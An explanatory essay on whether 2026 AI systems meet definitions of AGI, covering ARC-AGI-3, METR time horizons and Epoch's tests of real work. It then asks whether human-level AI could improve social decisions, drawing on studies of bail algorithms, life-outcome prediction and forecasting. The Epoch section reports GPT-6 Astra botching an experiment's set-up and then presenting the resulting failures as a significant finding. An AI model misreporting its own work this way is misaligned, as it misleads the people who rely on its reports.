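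*Turing cycles*, a short blog reply to the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The evidence from later in the year fits this description well.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. He emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. A few days later, Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man is a neutral judge, since NVIDIA is a major partner of OpenAI.

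Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected some of the reactions. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Huxiu treats the disagreement itself as a sign that AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would have ended the argument, but people who define AGI differently could keep disagreeing however capable the machines became.

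The AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. It lists scores reported by OpenAI, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line. Astra has no results on some older tests. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain, the comparison offers only evidence from earlier GPT models.

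The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. An internal model more capable than Astra produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra formalised and verified the result. A company's systems may together be able to do nearly everything on a list even if no single system can.

### Two scores on one test

The best evidence for Brockman's view was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from earlier in 2026, reported that both models scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September with the organisers' standard software, or 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

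The gap between Astra's two scores comes mainly from how the software handles memory. A model produces long private reasoning before each move. The standard software discards that reasoning and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted software keeps the reasoning and, when the record gets too long, replaces it with a summary, which is called "compaction".

OpenAI had found the same problem in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but none of the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

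ARC Prize later tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard software, its score fell from 62.7% at the highest level to 17.5% at the second lowest. With the adapted software, it stayed above 96% at all six. Astra evidently needed little reasoning to work out the games, as long as it did not have to do so again before each move.

Which score is fairer depends on the purpose. Human players remember their plans between moves, so the adapted software gives the closer comparison with people. But ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same simple conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. Deciding what to write down for later is also a useful skill, and the lower score suggests that Astra is not yet very good at it. The score also counts moves, so even people fall well short of 100%. OpenAI estimates that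 the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Astra still compares favourably with people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and with the adapted software Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed it. It also invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and plan its moves. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone, but does not call Astra an AGI and points to the limits of the games. Unlike almost everything outside a game, they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

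### How long a task can they do?

METR, the testing organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, based on how long skilled people need for the same task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that it works on its own for 27 hours.

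METR's usual method is to have people with relevant experience attempt each task, record how long they take, and run the model on the same task several times. It then fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

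GPT-6's time horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% reliability to 70 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.6. If the same curve holds, the horizon at 90% is only about 18 minutes. An employer who can easily check the result and rerun the model may be satisfied with 50% reliability, but one who can't check it may need well over 90%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

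The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks. The older model GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Human times are especially uncertain for long tasks.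 In the January 2026 version of its test, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

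The larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The human times come from people who had little background on each task, like new employees, and someone who already knew the project might be much faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's data with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

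METR's November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The way companies train models partly explains these results. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works best when a program can check the answer at once, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

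### Can they do an employee's work?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of one another, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models score roughly the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

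Examples from the previous round show the kinds of failure that a score of 65% can obscure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who read the report without checking the set-up. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

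The finding of "none on any task" slightly understates the models' ability, because Epoch drops tasks that they have mastered. It removed basic chart-making after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Two Claude models also matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, but its test covers gathering context, choosing what matters and noticing one's own mistakes, which most benchmarks leave out.

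Researchers call this uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". Performance varies even between technical subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, asks how a system that surpasses people at advanced mathematics can fail at some elementary-school problems, or answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. The newest models are still uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". METR (2026) judged the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

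### Which definitions do they meet?

Today's systems pass Turing's test, at least in a five-minute conversation. They are also general in Agüera y Arcas's loose sense. Musser recalls a 2023 essay in which Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The evidence on learning efficiency is mixed. Astra learns ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than most people do. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of puzzle games cannot establish that a system has that ability. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first.

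Today's AI systems do not meet the stricter definitions based on work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that fails in even one does not qualify. Epoch's results make failure in research very likely. OpenAI's charter is less demanding in scope but requires high autonomy, which a system lacks if someone has to check its reports for invented findings. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of full marks on ten abilities also looks out of reach for now because of weak long-term memory. Huxiu notes that Astra does not keep the notation it invents for a game, so it cannot build on it in later tasks.

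Test results do not yet show whether today's systems meet the other definitions, including Google DeepMind's ten-faculty profile, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and Searle's strong AI. Chen and colleagues' standard, "almost all" the mental tasks a human can do, is hard to apply because there is no agreed list of tasks. Today's systems would pass easily if the list were mostly examination questions and short technical problems, but they would fail if it consisted of projects that last for months.

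## Why might human-level AI solve problems that societies have not?

At an August 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague, Tomas Mikolov, then a research scientist at Facebook, argued that people are very bad at predicting what will happen in 20 or 30 years. He said that much smarter AI, in "some sort of symbiotic relationship" with people, could help them avoid disasters, and that the danger for humanity might be failing to achieve AI.

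Governments have to make long-term predictions even if they are bad at it. A power station may run for forty years, and a pension scheme will have to pay people who are now at school, so decisions about either depend on a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. A system that made these forecasts much more accurate could prevent a great deal of waste and suffering.

Futurism's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Could Run The World Better Than Humans Ever Could*, a report on the talk, gives deforestation as an example of human short-sightedness. People cleared rainforests because they were unaware of the slow damage or uninterested in it. Better forecasts would help those who were unaware, but would do little about those who did not care. The title goes further than Mikolov's remarks, which were about AI helping people, not running the world.

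Many other speakers were more worried that people would misuse AI, and most of the panellists wanted governments, companies and universities to agree on rules before they were needed. In *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, Marek Rosa, whose company GoodAI organised the event, lists safety and social effects among the conference's topics. Many attendees had reason to see these concerns as near-term, since 37% of respondents to a poll of attendees expected human-level AI within ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018).

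### Solving intelligence first

When Demis Hassabis was looking for investors in DeepMind in 2010, his business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis, who still runs the company, explained that "everything else" originally meant the big questions in science and medicine, but he now understands it more broadly. He also said he would be much more worried about climate, energy and disease if he did not think something like AI was on its way.

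Building human-level AI is attractive because one success could lead to many others. Talented researchers are scarce, and those who work on malaria can't also work on nuclear fusion. A machine that could do research in any field would ease the shortage in all of them at once.

*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses three requirements for a problem to suit today's AI methods: a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein folding met all three. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, biologists had already worked out about 150,000 structures, and a folding protein tends towards the shape with the lowest free energy. AlphaFold learned enough from the known structures to predict about 200 million more.

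Searching for a better battery material fits this description well, because chemists can test or simulate candidates and can specify the properties they want. Choosing a climate policy fits it badly, because although there are a vast number of possible combinations of taxes, subsidies and rules, there is only one planet to try them on, and people disagree about the objective. At Stanford, Hassabis himself called for economists to work out how everyone could share the benefits of AI, and for philosophers to consider what would give people purpose. He also said that the industry should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it.

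### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the most detailed case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such AI is well above human level, so his conclusions apply to HLAI only to the extent that speed and numbers can make up for lower ability.

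Amodei's main idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter would help with a given problem, and what else would run short.

Suppose researchers on a ten-year project spend four years thinking and six waiting for experiments to finish. AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the total to just over six years, and AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would hardly improve on that. To do much better, it would have to reduce the waiting, for example by choosing more informative experiments or running many at once.

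Amodei names five limits of this kind:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.
- Lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a vastly more powerful computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
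- Human constraints. Laws, habits and governments can hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- Physical laws. Nothing can travel faster than light, for instance.

All but the last of these limits can loosen over time. AI might develop laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals, or help improve the clinical trial system.

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Since most discoveries do not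 depend on one another, AI could pursue many at the same time.

He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

The CRISPR example is suggestive, but hindsight makes the discovery look easier than it was. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many other oddities in bacteria, and a cleverer researcher would still have had to pick the right one. A million AI researchers could follow up far more of these oddities if they had enough laboratories.

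Amodei becomes less confident as the problems become more social. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. But he doubts that AI could plan a whole economy, and does not think governments should hand economic policy to AI even if it could. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it.

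Amodei discusses institutions more in his later essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) keeps the same definition of powerful AI but thinks it is deeply unclear whether social and political systems are mature enough for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that regulators could delay the medical benefits. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, and a large increase in candidates could overload it.

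Amodei's public forecasts have become bolder. In a November 2026 clip quoted in Reece's *Disease relics* (2026), he says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past", and he thinks this will take less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) traces the forecast to a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering. It points out that his 2024 essay counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI and set a different goal for each disease. For Alzheimer's, the essay hoped for prevention and warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. The video was meant to sell shares, so it is not the best guide to how sure he is. In later remarks reported in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026), he said that "all we have are early results" and that clinical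 trials would still take time.

### Better tools for public decisions

A more modest proposal is to leave people in charge and give them better tools. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, begins with how institutions fail. Sometimes they misunderstand the facts or fail to foresee a problem. At other times they know about the problem but do not act or coordinate a response.

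For failures of understanding, the guide suggests AI that checks facts, forecasts events and models the effects of policies. For failures of coordination, it suggests AI that looks for agreements and monitors whether the parties keep them. A negotiation tool might test a vast number of possible deals before proposing one.

The coordination tools apply to cases that Mikolov's argument about foresight doesn't cover. The guide cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war, even when a settlement would be better for every side, because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. A better forecast of the casualties might not solve those problems, but a monitoring system that both sides trusted could make a promise to disarm believable.

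80,000 Hours also points out that AI can practise a task millions of times. Practice helps much less with tasks like school reform, where results may take ten years to appear. AI tools may therefore become good at short-term questions well before they are good at the long-term ones that worried Mikolov.

Rapid technological change would make such tools more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If the last century had been sped up in the same way, the paper suggests, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. AI advisers could help people keep up, though human thinking speed and institutional timetables would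 still slow decisions.

80,000 Hours describes the field as immature and suggests that perhaps a few hundred people should work in it for now. Its optimism rests partly on the assumption that most people mean well. A tool that improves forecasting or negotiation would also help people who want to exploit others.

### Finding, advising and deciding

AI has different jobs in these proposals. It can find solutions, such as a drug or a cheaper battery, which people then adopt or ignore. It can also advise, for example by forecasting the effects of a tax, or make the decisions itself. Hassabis mainly describes AI that finds solutions, while Mikolov and 80,000 Hours describe AI that advises. Amodei wants both, and suggests that AI could help judges reach more consistent verdicts without replacing them.

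*Should Politicians be Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview with Mark Waser published by the technology think tank IEET, considers letting AI make political decisions. It attributes Julius Caesar's destruction of the Roman Republic to vanity and ambition, and suggests that AI politicians could focus on improving infrastructure, safety and health because they would have no egos to satisfy.

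Evidence that AI can do one of these jobs is weak evidence that it can do another. AlphaFold's success shows that AI can solve a well-defined scientific problem, but we can infer very little from it about whether AI would make a good finance minister.

### Four premises, and what they require of climate policy

The general argument that HLAI would solve social problems can be set out in four premises:

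1. Much social failure comes from poor foresight and judgement.
2. Human-level AI would have better foresight and judgement than the people who now decide.
3. Its judgement would lead to action.
4. It would serve aims that people accept.

The first three can be partly true. If poor judgement causes half the harm from some problem, AI corrects half of those errors, and governments act on half of the corrections, then an eighth of the harm would disappear. For a problem as large as climate change, that would still be an enormous benefit.

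Suppose a government asks an AI system how to cut its country's emissions over the next 30 years. Premise 1 may seem doubtful here because institutions ignored climate scientists' warnings for decades, but governments can still misjudge which technologies to subsidise or where to build sea defences. They may also fail to find a workable agreement. Each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so a government can foresee the damage and still wait for others to act. Premise 1 can explain much of the failure on climate only if "judgement" includes the skill of finding agreements that overcome this incentive to wait.

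Premise 2 requires the AI to predict better than experts equipped with the best existing models, since it would replace or assist those experts. It would need to predict how fast solar power will get cheaper, how drivers will respond to a fuel tax and whether the next government will repeal it. Nobody can score a 30-year forecast until 30 years have passed, so experiments on machine forecasting have to use shorter periods. Testing a language model on past events is also difficult, because its training data may include the outcomes.

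Whether premise 3 holds depends a good deal on which job the AI does. If it recommends a carbon tax, parliament has to pass the tax and later governments have to keep it. If it finds a source of clean energy that is cheaper than coal, many buyers will switch without any new law. Amodei relies on this second route. He expects better technology to make climate action so much cheaper that many objections to it no longer matter. He notes that mobile phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa through markets, while technologies that depend on collective political decisions, such as nuclear power, are more easily blocked. An AI with the power to decide would not have to persuade parliament, but somebody would first have to give it that power.

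Premise 4 raises questions that better forecasts would not resolve. Economists compare present and future costs using a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the weight of a cost for each year of delay. At a rate of 1%, a trillion dollars of climate damage in 100 years counts as about $370 billion today. At 5%, it counts as less than $8 billion. An expensive programme of emission cuts could therefore be worthwhile at 1% and a waste of money at 5%, even if everyone agreed on exactly how the climate would change.

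The choice of discount rate depends partly on how much people today owe to those who will live a century from now. An AI adviser can show the results for several rates and let voters choose, but an AI that sets the policy has to use one rate, and whoever chooses it will largely determine the policy. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies could safely be given full control of such powerful systems, and he wants checks on both.

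## Do machines predict social outcomes better than people do?

The case for letting HLAI advise on social problems depends on whether it can predict outcomes better than the people who now make the decisions. Researchers tested this idea on a small scale long before language models existed. They gave an expert and a formula the same facts about a case and checked which predicted the outcome more accurately.

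### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). They covered questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would pass a course. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the evidence, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines it, for instance by adding a point for each past conviction. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl found, the rule did at least as well as the expert.

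In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those made by mechanical rules. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were close. Experts did worse relative to the rules when the evidence included an interview with the person.

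Many of these rules were simple enough to work out on paper, so intelligence cannot explain their success. Much of that success comes from consistency, because a rule always gives the same answer to the same facts and an expert may not. But experts should sometimes overrule a formula, provided they can distinguish decisive facts from hunches. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts, correctly in most weeks, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore it.

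Some later comparisons were closer. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people without legal training predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as well as statistical algorithms did. When Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), they got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each answer whether they were right. Algorithms also won when the researchers supplied more facts about each defendant. Both conditions are closer to those in court, where judges have a full file and may wait months to learn how a decision turned out.

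### Bail and the missing outcomes

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past New York City cases and compared it with the judges.

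Comparing algorithms with judges is difficult because researchers can observe what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. This is called the selective-labels problem. Suppose the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed. The judge may have seen him threaten a witness in the courtroom, which the file does not record. If judges often have such information, jailed defendants are more dangerous than released defendants with identical files, and a researcher who treats the two groups alike will overrate the algorithm.

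Kleinberg and colleagues could get round part of the problem because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one 80. From the lenient judge's 90, the algorithm picks the 10 it rates as riskiest, as if to jail them. The remaining 80 really went free, so their outcomes are on record, and the researchers can compare them with those of the strict judge's 80.

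The algorithm was better than the judges at choosing whom to jail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, explains that stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not mainly the most dangerous ones. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than they did at reducing crime, which again suggests that their inconsistency was part of the problem.

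The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. It could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, but a city could not have both in full. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how they would behave from similar defendants who went free. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though the simulated reductions extended to every category of crime, including violent crime. They were also possible while reducing racial disparities.

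A judge might seem mistaken only because they care about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. *Man and machine* reports that Ashesh Rambachan (2024) relaxed the assumptions about what judges want and still estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This estimate is compatible with most judges making no such mistakes.

### What judges do with the advice

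In real courts, algorithms usually only advise, and judges can overrule them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in which judges had done so. In those cases, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. But the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so a court would do better to identify those judges than to abolish overrides.

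An algorithm's advice can change people's decisions without improving the results. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied courts that introduced risk scores for sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

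Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges being able to point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. If that is right, judges may follow bad recommendations for the same reason they follow good ones.

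*Does AI help humans make better decisions? (2024)* reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which is the best design for measuring the effect of advice. Judges received a recommendation of either cash bail or release without payment in randomly selected cases. The advice did not make their decisions more accurate, and the recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judges. The tool was very different from New York's, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Wisconsin's recommendation came from a fixed formula that combined three risk scores with local considerations, such as how much misbehaviour the county would tolerate. New York's algorithm had learned patterns from a very large number of cases. We can therefore infer little about one algorithm from a study of another, and even less about HLAI.

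### Why lives are hard to predict

Bail algorithms predict what will happen within months, but social policy often depends on predictions over many years, such as which children will struggle at school. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), tested how well researchers could make such long-term predictions.

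The data came from a study that had followed 4,242 American families from a child's birth. Teams received thousands of variables covering the years up to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. These were the child's school grades and "grit" (persistence), and whether the family had suffered material hardship, been through an eviction, or had a main caregiver who lost a job or took part in job training. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families, to train their models, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen. The score was

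R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best entries from the 160 teams with valid submissions scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so agreement among the models was not evidence that they were right.

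The challenge did not include human forecasters, so it gives no reason to think that a social worker would have done better. It also took place before today's language models, and better methods might extract more from the same records. How much more depends on why the predictions failed. Ian Lundberg and colleagues investigated this in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), interviewing 40 of the families in depth. They combined the interviews with a standard way of dividing up prediction error. For people with the same recorded characteristics x, the average squared error of a prediction ŷ is

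Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − ŷ)².

The first term is the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. Two nine-year-olds with the same record may have different outcomes because one girl's father falls ill when she is twelve, or because one has a devoted grandmother whom no survey recorded. The second term is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record, which arises because the model has learned from too few cases or in the wrong way.

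A more intelligent machine can shrink only the second term. Reducing the first term requires new information, such as more frequent or more intrusive surveys, and some of that information does not exist yet when the forecaster makes the prediction. Nobody knows exactly how the error in the Fragile Families Challenge divides between the two terms. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that we should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large amounts of data.

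This is consistent with the bail results, since an algorithm can rank defendants better than judges do and still be wrong about many of them. Weak predictions can be useful for a cheap and harmless programme, like extra reading lessons, but they are a poor reason to take a child from its parents.

### Forecasting world events

Human experts have a poor record in politics and economics too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting their forecasts in the 1980s and found them barely more accurate than chance. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how Tetlock later found some exceptions, the superforecasters, against whom AI forecasts are now usually measured.

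Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 80%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe, since overstating or understating their confidence tends to worsen their score.

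ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers cannot be in a model's training data. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

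Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Harford gives scores on ForecastBench's index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier). Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special preparation a little over 61. The top two scores are nearly equal, but both are closer to 50 than to 100.

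The human figure also dates from 2024, when the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions. The organisers use a statistical adjustment to compare it with the results of machines answering different questions in 2026. They acknowledge that this grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair.

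Its other complaint is that AI systems can copy prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects the crowd's estimate. Some ForecastBench questions come from these markets, and the test shows forecasters the price. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Dominus (2026), in a forum post, calculated that by August 442 of the 527 entrants had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not reliably beaten it either. A system that only repeats market prices would be of little use to a government, because most questions a government asks have no market.

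The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a better-matched contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

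| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is essentially 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means that they gave it about a quarter of one per cent less.

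The professionals may still be slightly better than the bots. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, but four did in the summer. Metaculus based the spring comparison on only 99 questions that both groups answered, and given the margin of error, either group could have been slightly ahead. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of those questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a wider margin.

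Adding more bots did not help. In the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08, because weak forecasters diluted the strong ones.

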